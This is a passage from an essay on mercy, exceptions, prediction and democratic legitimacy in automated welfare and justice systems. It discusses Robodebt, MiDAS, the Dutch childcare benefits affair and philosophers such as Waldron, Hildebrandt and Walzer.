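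The two reasons also differ in what the father can demand. If the official refuses to cancel the fine for the month in hospital, she treats him unjustly, and he has grounds for an appeal. If she refuses to waive the rest, she may be hard-hearted, but she does not owe him that. *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (Markosian, 2013) discusses a related problem that the medieval philosopher Anselm raised. If justice requires giving people what they deserve, it is hard to see how a judge can be both just and merciful. Equity avoids this problem because it corrects a mistake about what the father deserves.

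Aristotle did not sharply separate equity from mercy. He also called people equitable when they take less than their due even though the law is on their side, which is closer to mercy.

### Whether a machine could be merciful

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate "even in principle". They place their argument in a tradition of thought about criminal justice running from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. Because their claim about automation covers every possible machine, the failings of current systems cannot prove it.

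One argument for it starts from the fact that nobody deserves mercy. Suppose the agency programs its system to waive fines for parents who have lost a child in the past year. The father would then meet a condition and could claim the waiver as a right. The agency would have a kinder rule, but any mercy in it would have come from the people who adopted it. The argument works well against programs that follow fixed rules, but a large language model needs no such condition. It could read the father's letter and recommend a waiver even though no instruction entitled him to one.

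A defender can answer that the model would still lack concern for the father. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, similarly argues that robot judges cannot experience punishment as a human being does. But if mercy has to come from a being that can suffer, today's machines lack it largely by definition, and that doesn't show what the father loses if the fine is cancelled either way. He may lose the knowledge that someone chose to forgive him, which can matter to a person, though probably less when the forgiveness is a form letter from an official he never meets.

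The definition also allows for a machine that could suffer and stand trial, like the robot defendants that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joked about, and it is hard to see why such a machine could never be merciful. The words "in principle" therefore seem too strong. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (UConn School of Law, 2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, more cautiously describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than consistency. Markosian observes that people have wildly different intuitions about supposed cases of mercy, which is another reason to be cautious about saying what could never count as mercy.

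### Individual justice and the people who provide it

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human judgement by appealing to "individual justice" rather than mercy. This is the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A statistical system cannot do this, because it works by generalising. Adding more facts about the father only narrows the group of people it compares him with. Binns sees this as a reason to involve people even if they don't catch the machine's errors.

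Officials generalise too. A caseworker recognises an honest mistake partly because she has seen hundreds of them. But if she has time, she can question the man in front of her to check whether the pattern fits his case, and change her mind based on his answers. If an agency sends only some files to an official, it also has to decide who gets individual justice.

Whether she uses the opportunity depends on her outlook and her workplace. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency while researching *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He describes three moral dispositions that street-level officials tend to fall into. Indifferent officials process people efficiently and keep their distance. Enforcers think their main task is to protect the programme from cheats, and caregivers do everything they can for the client at the desk. Each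 disposition reflects a real concern but leaves out others. An enforcer might see only fraud in the father's two months of silence, and a caregiver might spend the whole morning on him while the queue grows. Zacka thinks that a good official can move between these dispositions but that heavy workloads and conflicting demands push people to settle into one. Colleagues with different dispositions can correct one another by arguing about cases.

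Zacka's close observation shows how such habits form, but not how common each one is. His account suggests that discretion alone would have done little for the Dutch parents in a service whose managers had promised savings from fighting fraud. Enforcers with more discretion might have made fewer exceptions than critics hoped.

### A right to be an exception

No agency can examine every case closely. *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen, 2022) and then *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) propose that an agency should take more care when it might do more harm. In both papers, a data-driven rule is one that a program has learned from past cases, such as a risk score. Under their proposal, a decision-maker must take appropriate care to exclude the possibility that someone is an exception to such a rule before using it against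 her.

The right has three parts. Harm is what the person may suffer, and it sets the standard for the other two. Individualization is the extent to which the rule takes her particular circumstances into account. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains, which more information can reduce but never eliminate, because people can still choose to act differently from others who resemble them. Cen and Raghavan imagine a system that decides at birth whether to confine a baby for life as a future murderer. Even if it used every fact available that day, too much would remain uncertain to justify such a harm. Extra detail can also create doubt, because a program that compares a patient with similar earlier patients will find fewer matches the more precisely it describes her.

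Exceptions have four technical sources. With sampling bias, the training data contain too few cases of some kind, such as grandparents raising a grandchild, for the program to learn much about them. With limited model capacity, the program is too simple for the real pattern, as when it fits a straight line to a curve. Distribution shift occurs when an agency uses a program on a population or period unlike the one it learned from, as when a system trained on American criminal cases is applied in Britain. With partial observability, the data lack the fact that distinguishes two people, so the father in hospital and a man who deliberately hid his partner's wages may have identical files.

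Better data and models can help with the first three sources, but to deal with partial observability, someone has to ask the father what happened, or at least read what he writes. Cen and Raghavan noted in 2022 that most data-driven rules had fixed inputs and could not consider a new kind of fact the way a judge can. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, and researchers have begun to test whether the models make the right exceptions once they have the facts.

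Before using a rule, the decision-maker would have to assess the possible harm, justify how far the rule is tailored to individuals, and show that the decision takes the remaining uncertainty into account. If an official has the final say, the system must present that uncertainty in a form the official can use. The person affected could contest the decision in a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. They would first have to show that the agency had failed in one of these duties. The agency could reply that doing better would have taken excessive resources or done disproportionate harm to others, and the person could answer with a workable alternative.

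She would not have to prove that the outcome was wrong, which is often impossible. For example, a defendant jailed before trial cannot show that he would have come to court if released. Cen and Raghavan add that a system that decided by coin toss would sometimes be correct but would still be unfit for sentencing. An agency can also make a mistake while respecting the right.

This would move much of the burden of proof to the decision-maker. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a complaint by Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had consulted a risk score calculated by a secret method. The court reasoned in part that Loomis could have denied or explained the information behind the score. Cen and Raghavan object that he could hardly have checked the data used to build the system, and that accuracy across many defendants did not show that the score suited him.

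The right to be an exception does not guarantee a human decision, because Cen and Raghavan accept a machine as decision-maker if it takes due care. It also covers only rules learned from data, so it would not have protected Dutch parents from a work instruction that people had written. Cen and Raghavan single out learned rules because they rely on averages, fail in ways that are hard to foresee and can repeat the same mistake very quickly. The last reason also applies to a work instruction that a whole tax service follows. An agency should arguably have to take the same care whenever it applies a rule in bulk.

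### What 99 percent accuracy can hide

Suppose a system orders 10,000 claimants to repay money and is right about 99 percent of them. If all 100 errors fall on the 200 claimants with unusual circumstances, the system is wrong about half of that group and right about everyone else. The overall error rate doesn't show this because the group is only 2 percent of the claimants (0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01).

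Cen and Raghavan leave it to others to measure harm, but a standard calculation from decision theory shows why the claimant's group matters. Let *H* be the harm of wrongly ordering repayment, *B* the harm of wrongly letting someone keep the money, and *p* the probability that the order is right. The order does less expected harm than leaving the claimant alone only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that *p* must exceed *H* / (*H* + *B*). If wrongly ordering repayment is 49 times as bad as wrongly letting someone keep the money, the agency needs to be more than 98 percent certain. The system's average of 99 percent is above that threshold, but its 50 percent among the unusual claimants is far below it.

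Giving every case to an official might lead to more mistakes. If officials were right 90 percent of the time, they would make 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases, ten times as many as the system. If they decided only the 200 unusual cases at that rate, the total would fall from 100 mistakes to 20. The agency would first have to find those 200 cases, and Cen and Raghavan observe that an agency that already knew where its rule failed could correct the rule. But an agency can often notice that a case is odd before it knows the right answer, especially if the claimant has an easy way to explain what happened.

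### Judgement and practice

The philosopher Jeff Malpas rejects the assumption that judgement is fundamentally a form of calculation. Kant also argues in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that no rule can fully determine how it should be applied. If an official needs a second rule to decide whether the father "failed to report" while unconscious, she will need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. At some point she has to see for herself whether the case fits. Kant thought equity had no place in the civil courts, but he held that even strict rule-following takes judgement, which people can practise but cannot learn from instructions.

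The argument shows that rules are not enough, but not that only people can supply what is missing. A machine-learning system also classifies new cases without a written rule for each. Some philosophers reply that this never replaces judgement, because people still have to decide what the classification is for and what to do with it. That may be true, but it helps the father little if those people designed the system years ago and never learn of his case.

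*Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023) examines *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. It divides this ability into seven elements: awareness of what one does not know, emotion, sensory perception, experience, intuition, general knowledge and practical skill. Koutsikouri and her colleagues argue that most of these cannot be transferred to AI. One example is a nurse who stays alert to the possibility that a routine complaint hides something serious. Their argument is conceptual, and they tested no system. They say that automated systems cannot deal with the unknown because they need known data and fixed goals, but a language model can now ask the father why he did not report the income. Their point about emotion is harder to dismiss, since a caseworker's unease about a family may make her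 look again.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raise a different worry, which would remain even if machines decided more fairly than people. Following Aristotle, they think people acquire practical wisdom by using it. Someone becomes generous by repeatedly working out how much to give, to whom and when. People get much of this practice at work, when they decide whom to hire, whom to lend to or how severely to punish. If machines take over those decisions, people may lose the ability to make them well.

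Eisikovits and Feldman draw on a story that the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe tell about Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him eleven months, less than the legal minimum, and let him out during the day to work. He served the sentence and found a new job, but the prosecution appealed and a higher court required the minimum. Forer imposed it, then resigned. Her case involved no machine, so the loss of practice that Eisikovits and Feldman fear can come from rigid law as well as from software.

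The prediction seems plausible, but it needs evidence that follows officials over time. Automation might help if it took away routine files and left caseworkers more time for difficult ones. But a new caseworker learns what is unusual by seeing many ordinary cases, and someone who handles only the strange ones may lose that sense. An agency could let staff decide a share of ordinary cases for practice, much as hospitals let trainee surgeons operate. Some claimants would receive a less accurate decision for the benefit of later ones, so a senior colleague would have to check the work.

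### Exceptions and equal treatment

If the official waives the father's fine, other people who broke the same rule still have to pay. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that using automated systems to avoid official discretion can promote both freedom and equality. They rely on theories in which these ideals mean the absence of domination and hierarchy between people. On this view, an official who can waive the fine has power over the father even if she is kind, and he has a reason to please her. Designers also hold power over claimants, but he does not have to flatter them in person. Requiring the official to give reasons and allowing the father to appeal would reduce his dependence on her but not end it.

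Officials can make exceptions and still treat people equally if they apply the same reasons to everyone. The official who cancels the fine for the month in hospital must give a reason, which is that the man could not report. That reason covers everyone who was unable to report, including people who never asked for an exception. The agency can record it, look for similar files and change the rule if there are many. Without the exception, the agency would treat an unconscious man and a deliberate cheat alike, even though the rule was meant to address exactly what separates their cases. The complaint about unequal treatment remains justified when exceptions stay secret or go only to people who know how to ask.

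The same answer does not work for mercy. If the daughter's death is a reason to waive the remaining €2,000 for every bereaved parent, the waiver becomes a rule. If it is a reason only for this official on this day, another grieving parent pays €2,000 because he met a stricter official. The law is therefore a better place to deal with recurring hardships, for instance through a hardship clause, which leaves individual mercy for rare cases.

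Forbidding exceptions does not ensure equal treatment either. In the 1970s many American states made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes, hoping for more consistent sentences. As Cen and Raghavan recount, many juries refused to convict murderers because a conviction meant an automatic death sentence. Mandatory minimum sentences also shifted power to prosecutors, who could choose the charge in private. Juries and prosecutors were still making exceptions, but they did not have to explain them. In 1976 the Supreme Court required courts to consider the individual offender's character and record before imposing death.

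Evidence on who benefits from discretion is mixed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research on child-protection hotlines, where staff helped narrow racial gaps by adjusting how they responded to risk scores. It also notes that discretion can make decisions worse when their quality depends mostly on accurate prediction. An agency that records every request for an exception and the reason for each answer can check whether migrants and citizens succeed equally often, but its records will not include claimants whom a caseworker discouraged from asking.

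## The case for leaving citizens free to surprise the state and to err

An official who makes an exception looks at something a person has already done. Governments also act on what they expect people to do, and some newer tools prevent people from doing it. Critics of these practices want the state to give citizens more freedom, but they have different citizens in mind. A former prisoner whom a program rates as dangerous may never offend again. A man may choose to spend his benefit money on alcohol. A mother may enter the wrong date on a form. Each case needs its own argument, since a state could stop forecasting crime and still ruin people for entering a wrong date.

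### The incomputable self

Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that privacy should protect people as "incomputable" once machines draw conclusions about them from data. She means the whole person, not a small secret core left over after a computer has calculated the rest. Analysts can turn the same life into data in many ways, and each gives a different picture of who someone is. Hildebrandt thinks people become themselves partly by responding to such pictures. An agency may class a woman as long-term unemployed, and she may accept the label, resent it or set out to disprove it. The data behind the label cannot include her response because they were collected before she responded.

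The idea draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who in *The Human Condition* (1958) used "natality" to mean people's ability to begin something new. Every birth brings someone into the world who may start something nobody planned, and adults keep this ability. Arendt contrasted such action with behaviour, the regular conduct that statistics describe, and wrote that the new always happens against "the overwhelming odds of statistical laws". Hildebrandt adds that developers can train a program only on past data, so it can forecast someone's future only as far as that future resembles the past.

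Her main worry is that officials who believe a forecast will rearrange a person's surroundings to suit it, which may leave that person fewer ways to act differently. This can happen even when the forecast is accurate. Austria's employment service, for example, developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, and planned to concentrate its more expensive support on people with middling chances. Someone with a low score would have had less help finding work, and so less chance to prove the score wrong.

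### What is wrong with acting on a forecast

If an official accuses a claimant of hiding income last March, they can check her bank statements. She has no such evidence against a forecast that she will hide income next March. If the agency refuses her application because of the forecast, she never gets the chance to show she would have been honest. The agency has treated a choice that is still hers as if she had already made it. Most people would tolerate this to prevent a grave harm, but the agency needs a justification even when the forecast is good.

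Acting on a forecast can also help make it true. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely. The paper uses "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to forecast something about individuals and then base decisions on the forecast. This definition excludes programs that apply an agency's existing eligibility rules. On a strict reading, it also excludes programs that look for errors in forms people have already submitted, as the model in the Dutch childcare benefits affair did.

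To explain their concerns about such systems, Wang and her colleagues imagine an American state that abolishes the minimum driving age and licenses teenagers by predicted accident risk. The state expects teenagers to have 15 percent fewer accidents, even with 10 percent more teenagers driving. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers fail more often, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail cannot find out why, so they have no useful way to appeal. A fixed minimum age is a cruder measure of risk, but it lets every teenager know when she will be old enough to drive.

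Wang and colleagues compiled 47 systems that fit their definition from 387 reports, articles and web pages. They studied eight closely, including programs that rate defendants, families and job applicants, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. Two of the flaws are that developers often predict a convenient stand-in for what they care about, such as arrests instead of crimes, and that the forecasts are not very accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default and that its developers should have to show otherwise.

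### How well anyone can predict a life

Recent research supports them on accuracy. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes for them and their families at age fifteen. They had more than 15,000 items of information and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median score was 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. For the typical outcome, the best procedure beat a model that used a single item of information by only 0.01.

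Some outcomes were easier to predict. Household income scored 0.53, and whether the parents were married to each other scored 0.63. Cantrell and colleagues also caution that social services often forecast only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier than forecasting six years ahead. Agencies usually have records on many more people than the 2,121 families in this analysis, but they know less about each person.

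Dutch researchers tested whether far more data would help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents would have a child within three years. Some teams had government registers covering about six million people of the relevant ages. Of the people the best register-based model predicted would have a child, 55 percent did. The model missed 36 percent of those who had one.

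Other models used a survey that asked people about their plans. When the researchers compared the best model of each kind on the same people, the register model made larger errors, though the test group had only 395 people. Most of the survey models did worse than a simple formula based on whether people said they wanted children and when. Hildebrandt could take some encouragement from this, since people's stated intentions contained information that decades of state records did not.

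Unpredictability is not the same as freedom. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and found that it alone would keep even a model with very good information from perfect accuracy. But a couple who want a child and do not conceive have not begun something new in Arendt's sense, while a friend who always keeps her promises is free even though she is easy to predict. Low accuracy is a good practical reason to distrust forecasts, but it does not prove that people are incomputable.

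Accuracy may also improve. *LifeSentence* (2026) presents a language model trained on descriptions of life events, and mentions an earlier system, life2vec, which found signals of mortality in the records of six million Danes. In the Dutch competition, a language model and a system of the life2vec type did slightly worse than an older method. If later models do much better, the practical objection will weaken and the case will depend on the moral one.

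### Officials predict too, and some forecasts help

A caseworker who thinks a client will never hold down a job is also making a forecast, usually without recording it. There is little reason to expect her forecast to be better than a program's. Wang and her colleagues cite research in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a program American courts use to rate defendants. A formula that used two facts about the defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which used 137. Handing the forecast back to an official therefore does not answer Hildebrandt's objection. It may limit the damage, because one caseworker's prejudice affects fewer people than a national program does.

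Forecasts can also help agencies reach people before a crisis. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of a homelessness prevention service in New York, where a model with 15 risk factors would have identified people at risk better than staff did. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) found that first-time homelessness was rare and hard to predict over short periods, but its best models still did clearly better than the base rate. An agency that refused to use such forecasts would still have to choose whom to help, and it might make worse choices.

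The same error rate can be acceptable for one purpose and outrageous for another. Suppose a city used the Dutch register model to send people information about nursery places. Of every 100 letters, 45 would go to people who had no child in those three years and could throw the letter away. If an employer used the model to avoid hiring future parents, those 45 would be refused a job over a child they did not have. The other 55 would have an equally good complaint, even though the model was right about them, because having a child is no reason to refuse someone work.

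Help can still go to the wrong people. One American program chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, which made people with poor access to doctors look healthier than they were. Help also stops being an offer if refusing it counts against the person. A forecast that a family is in difficulty can justify a visit to offer support, but a visit to decide whether to remove a child needs evidence about that family.

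### A right to do wrong

The man who drinks away his benefit may be entirely predictable, so defending his freedom requires a reason why others should let him do something wrong. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offered one in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), where he argued that it can be wrong to stop people even when they are acting wrongly. His examples include a lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a deserving charity, and a voter who supports a racist party.

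A right to do wrong sounds contradictory only if having a right to do something means that doing it is permissible. Waldron used "right" to mean a claim against interference, which concerns what other people may do. A lottery winner is not morally permitted to be selfish with his money, but others have a duty not to seize it. They may still criticise him and try to change his mind.

*Rights to Do Wrong*, Pomona College's class notes on Waldron's article, distinguishes the claim that such rights can exist from the stronger claim that they must exist, given what rights are for. Waldron thought that rights protect choices that matter to the person making them, which are usually choices she can get morally wrong. If rights covered only harmless options, they would protect little more than trivial preferences. The notes add that choosing well loses some of its value when choosing badly is impossible.

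*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) disputes the stronger claim. It argues that people can develop a moral character by choosing among permissible options, because some of these are morally better than others. For example, someone may decide how much to give to charity beyond what duty requires. That seems correct about character, but it does not settle who should judge which options are permissible. A government allowed to block every wrong choice must first decide what is wrong, and it will sometimes be mistaken or act in its own interest.

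Public services raise Waldron's question directly. Until 2023, Australia put most of the benefits of some welfare recipients on a card that could not be used for alcohol or gambling. Both are legal, and people with wages were free to waste them on either. Defenders of the card could point to children who went without food when a parent drank. This is a serious reason to restrict that parent, but a weak one to restrict everyone in a district on the same benefit.

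### When technology makes a breach impossible

Waldron's examples are lawful acts, so they don't establish a right to break the law. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword approaches that question through what he calls technological management, the design of products, places and systems to make unwanted acts impossible. He imagines a golf club whose members must keep their carts off the greens. The club first relies on a rule, then adds cameras, and finally buys carts that stop by themselves at the edge of a green, which protects the greens but means members no longer decide whether to respect them.

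Brownsword wants to protect a community whose members try to do the right thing for the right reason. A rule states what people ought to do and leaves them to do it, while a design like the cart's only determines what they can do. He does not reject such designs in general, and a machine that stops when its guard is open takes away no choice worth keeping. He worries about a society in which design has replaced so many rules that people get little practice in following any.

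Timo Rademacher, a German legal scholar, asks whether constitutional law should recognise something like a right to violate the law. He thinks the usual constitutional objections to technology that forces compliance lose weight as AI becomes more powerful. For example, the objection that cameras often identify the wrong person weakens once they rarely do. He uses the idea of such a right to look for limits that would still hold after these improvements. The right need not mean freedom from punishment, since someone could remain able to break a rule and still have to pay the fine.

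People should be able to break the law for two reasons besides moral practice. First, a general rule will sometimes be wrong for a particular case. A driver taking an injured child to hospital, for example, may need to exceed the speed limit before anyone can grant an exception. Second, people change laws by breaking them. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama, and her arrest led to a boycott. A bus that physically kept black passengers out of certain seats would have enforced the same law without giving her a chance to disobey it.

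### Which offences the argument covers

The argument for leaving citizens room to err is weak for violence, theft, drunk driving and dumping poison, where the offender's freedom harms the victim. It gives no one a right to commit burglary, and householders can lock their doors without insulting the public's moral capacity. Philosophers sometimes distinguish acts that violate another person's rights from acts that are merely wrong. People have good reason to prevent the first kind, but preventing the second may be none of their business.

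The case for leaving citizens free to break the law is most plausible for offences that mainly affect the offender, such as using a banned drug alone, and for open disobedience to a law whose justice is disputed. It also covers some breaches that an emergency could justify, provided the harm is small or reversible. Speeding is a mixed case because it endangers others. A car that warns its driver, but lets her override the limit and explain herself later, would address most of the concern.

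The case for leaving citizens free to err does not cover deliberate benefit fraud, which takes money from other people and depends on secrecy, so it is neither a private vice nor a protest. A system that checks with the childminder before paying an invoice wrongs nobody. A claimant has a better case if she breaks a petty condition, for example by missing a pointless weekly appointment because she is looking after a sick neighbour. If the software stops her payment automatically, she has no chance to explain why she stayed away.

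### France's right to make a mistake

A person who makes an honest mistake does not need a right to do wrong, because she was trying to comply. France gave such people some protection in an August 2018 law intended to build trust between citizens and the state. Someone who breaks a rule for the first time, or makes a factual error when describing her situation, can correct it on her own initiative or after the authority invites her to. If she does so within the time the authority sets, the authority may not penalize her by fining her or withholding a benefit she is due.

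A citizen does not have to prove that she acted in good faith. In a dispute, the authority must prove fraud or bad faith, which the law defines as deliberately breaking a rule that applied to her. This matters most to people without lawyers or well-kept files, because it is very hard to prove that one did not intend something.

The right does not cover penalties that European Union law requires, breaches of rules that directly protect health, safety or the environment, penalties under a contract, or sanctions that regulators impose on the professionals they supervise. Official guidance also excludes late and missing declarations. Where the right does apply, it waives only the penalty, so an overpaid parent would still have to return the excess.

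A similar law might not have protected Dutch parents in the childcare benefits affair. A parent could have argued that losing a whole year's allowance over a signature was a penalty, but the tax service would probably have answered that it was only recalculating what she was entitled to.

There is little evidence on how the French right works in practice. Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, reported that little was known outside France about how it was applied, and saw a risk that it promised too much. It would help to know how often authorities invite people to correct an error and how often they allege bad faith instead. The right covers only a first mistake, which is awkward because someone who reads poorly or is seriously ill is likely to make a second one.

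### How a mismatch becomes a suspicion

Automated checks that compare a claimant's reports with another database can go wrong even when both are accurate. Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from the tax office and averaged it over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman was unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income, then found work at A$2,000 a fortnight. Her yearly income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation made it look as if she had concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits. The scheme then expected people like her to find old payslips and prove otherwise.

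At this point the agency knows only that two numbers differ. The cause could be fraud, an honest slip, a late report from an employer or different definitions of income. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that did not distinguish deliberate fraud from administrative errors. According to Ranchordás, it sent claimants multiple-choice questionnaires whose wording could lead them to admit to fraud inadvertently. Some notices went to old addresses or to online accounts people had stopped using, and the 30-day appeal period often ended before people knew they had been accused.

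Between October 2013 and September 2015, the system decided 40,195 cases without any human involvement. About 34,000 of these decisions, or 85 percent, were false accusations. Claimants who did not reply because they never saw the letter faced the same consequences as if they had confessed. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

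### Ranchordás's case for administrative empathy

Ranchordás argues that authorities should have a legal duty of empathy, by which she means understanding a situation from several perspectives, not sharing a claimant's feelings. Here too, she wants exceptions to stay rare. Before making any decision, the state would have to design forms and websites that people with limited skills can use, and keep a way for them to reach someone who can help. France, for example, set up a website that explains common mistakes people make after events such as a birth, a move or a death.

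She wants authorities to have a limited duty to forgive after a decision. An authority might accept a late appeal, allow more time to find evidence or hold another hearing for someone who was severely ill or extremely poor. It might also have to prove that its automated system's finding is correct, instead of leaving the citizen to disprove it. In 2020 the Dutch Council of State moved in this direction when it excused people who had missed a deadline because the authorities had published a building permit under an inconspicuous "Other Information" tab.

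Critics of empathy in law fear that it leads to uncertainty and favouritism. Ranchordás acknowledges research suggesting that officials' empathy often depends on how a citizen approaches them, and concerns that officials may feel it only for people like themselves. Her proposals partly avoid this problem because extra time and a reversed burden of proof do not depend on an official's sympathy. But the more precisely the law defines these duties, the less empathy they require. For example, a computer can extend a deadline for everyone who was in hospital. An official is more necessary when someone's trouble fits no category, or when the person is too ashamed or confused to explain it.

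### Using the same data to prompt a correction

An agency that notices a mismatch could begin by asking the claimant about it. Suppose an employer reports that a claimant started work on 3 March, but she has not mentioned a job. The system could send her the date and the wage that week and ask whether they are correct. If she confirms them, the agency adjusts the next payment and she owes little or nothing. If the employer has confused her with someone else, she can say so before any money is at stake. Only evidence of deception, such as a forged payslip, would start a fraud investigation.

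Speed matters here as much as leniency. An overpayment of €100 a month adds up to €100 if the agency asks about it after a month and €6,000 if it waits five years. Asking early would therefore protect even people to whom a court would later show no mercy. The agency would have to reach people who do not read official email, by letter or telephone if necessary, and could not treat silence as an admission.

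Estonia has gone further and removed many occasions for error. Its law forbids public bodies from asking for information that the state's linked databases already hold. The state also sends parents of a newborn a proposal for the benefits they are entitled to, which they only have to confirm. Ranchordás warns that larger and more diverse countries could not easily copy this. People may also confirm details without reading them, and an error in a register could then be treated as their own.

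Protecting people from mistakes in this way conflicts with Hildebrandt's concern. To spot every wrong date early, a state must link a great many records, which it could also use to forecast what people will do. Hildebrandt does not reject machine learning, but she wants the people it affects to help design it. She also connects reliable design with purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation should use data only for the purpose it has specified. A law could let an agency compare wages with claims to correct payments, but forbid it to use the results for risk scores. This limit would need outside supervision, because an agency may gain revenue when a system's purpose changes. MiDAS began as a way to ensure that unemployment payments went to eligible people, and after its focus shifted to detecting fraud, the penalties brought the agency more revenue than ever before.

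## The case for a public that may decide wrongly and officials who may refuse

A law that stops the tax service from using wage records for risk scores may be a mistake, since the scores might have found families in trouble before they fell into debt. Even if an AI system could predict the effects of such laws far better than voters and members of parliament, and drafted better ones, some political philosophers would deny that the system, or whoever ran it, had any right to make the law.

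### Being right and having the right to rule

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, argued in "Philosophy and Democracy" (1981) that the people's claim to rule does not rest on how much they know. He reasoned that they have to obey the laws, and can do so as free people only if they also make them. They therefore have "a right to act wrongly". He was writing about philosophers who work out ideal laws on their own and hope that judges will impose them. Someone who knows better may try to persuade the people, as any citizen may, but the knowledge gives him no authority over them.

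The argument applies equally when the better answer comes from a machine. If a government had, without a vote, replaced the Dutch parliament's nearly useless hardship clause with a better one written by an AI, thousands of parents might have escaped ruin. On Walzer's view, the government would still have wronged the voters, which it could have avoided by putting the draft before parliament.

The example also shows that the public's mistakes can harm a minority too small to outvote everyone else, in this case parents with childcare debts. Walzer lets courts protect political rights and strike down laws that discriminate against some members of the community. That might have covered the use of nationality in the risk model, but hardly a harsh rule that applied to every parent.

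The philosopher David Estlund agrees that expertise is not authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he imagines asking an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" But he doubts that fairness alone explains why people should vote. Choosing between two bills by coin toss would also treat all citizens equally, and most people would object because they expect voters to do better than chance. If results matter that much, there is some case for listening to a machine that gets far better results. Walzer can answer that voting, unlike a coin toss, lets citizens make their own law.

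Calling one policy "better" than another also requires a judgment about values. A system may correctly forecast that linking two databases would recover €50 million and expose 10,000 families to extra checks. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much weight privacy deserves against money, and no forecast can settle citizens' disagreement about that.

### Danaher on rule by algorithm

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, extended Estlund's reasoning to computers in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He assumes that a public procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand the grounds for its decisions. Both become harder when systems find patterns in more data than anyone could survey. The more a state relies on such systems, the less legitimate its decisions become, even if the results improve. Danaher doubts that remedies such as human review and better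 tools for citizens can keep up with the systems. He also doubts that societies will give them up, because the benefits are too attractive.

His premise is demanding. Few voters can follow a model of inflation or the Dutch childcare regulations, so they depend on judges, journalists and members of parliament who can. It seems more reasonable to require only that some people independent of the government can understand a decision and challenge it. Automated systems could sometimes meet that requirement, though opaque ones would not.

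The philosopher Seth Lazar is less pessimistic than Danaher. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he argues that power exercised through algorithms can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by people with the authority to use it. An AI that makes better policy meets at most the first of these conditions. A vote to use the AI might meet the other two.

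### What voters can hand over and take back

Voters already let experts decide important matters. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. Ministers still set the inflation target, the Bank explains its decisions to parliament, and the Treasury can take the power back in an emergency. Walzer cannot easily object to such arrangements, since a public that has the right to decide wrongly presumably also has the right to delegate decisions. It is hard to see why that right could never include delegating them to an AI.

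In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that a legislature should delegate only when it can state a clear goal and check whether the agency meets it. An inflation target of 2 percent meets this standard, unlike an instruction to make welfare fair. He would also leave major choices about values and about who gets what to the legislature. Lazar and Cuéllar make a similar distinction in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025). They think that AI agents could help citizens understand issues and organise, but that setting the agenda, forming a common will and making the final choice lose their value if people outsource them.

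Delegation must also remain reversible. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can hand over power but not its will. If today's voters gave up a decision for good, they would bind later voters who never agreed to it, and those voters would be in the position Walzer objects to.

Reversing the decision requires the legal power to do so, which is harder to use in some cases than in others. The British parliament can change the Bank of England's powers with an ordinary statute, while changing the European Central Bank's mandate requires the agreement of every member state. An agency may also lose the ability to do the work itself. If it stops hiring caseworkers and 15 percent of them leave each year, only about a fifth remain after ten years (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20), and few of those will have decided an ordinary case recently. Parliament could then vote to end the automation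 and have too few experienced caseworkers to take over the work.

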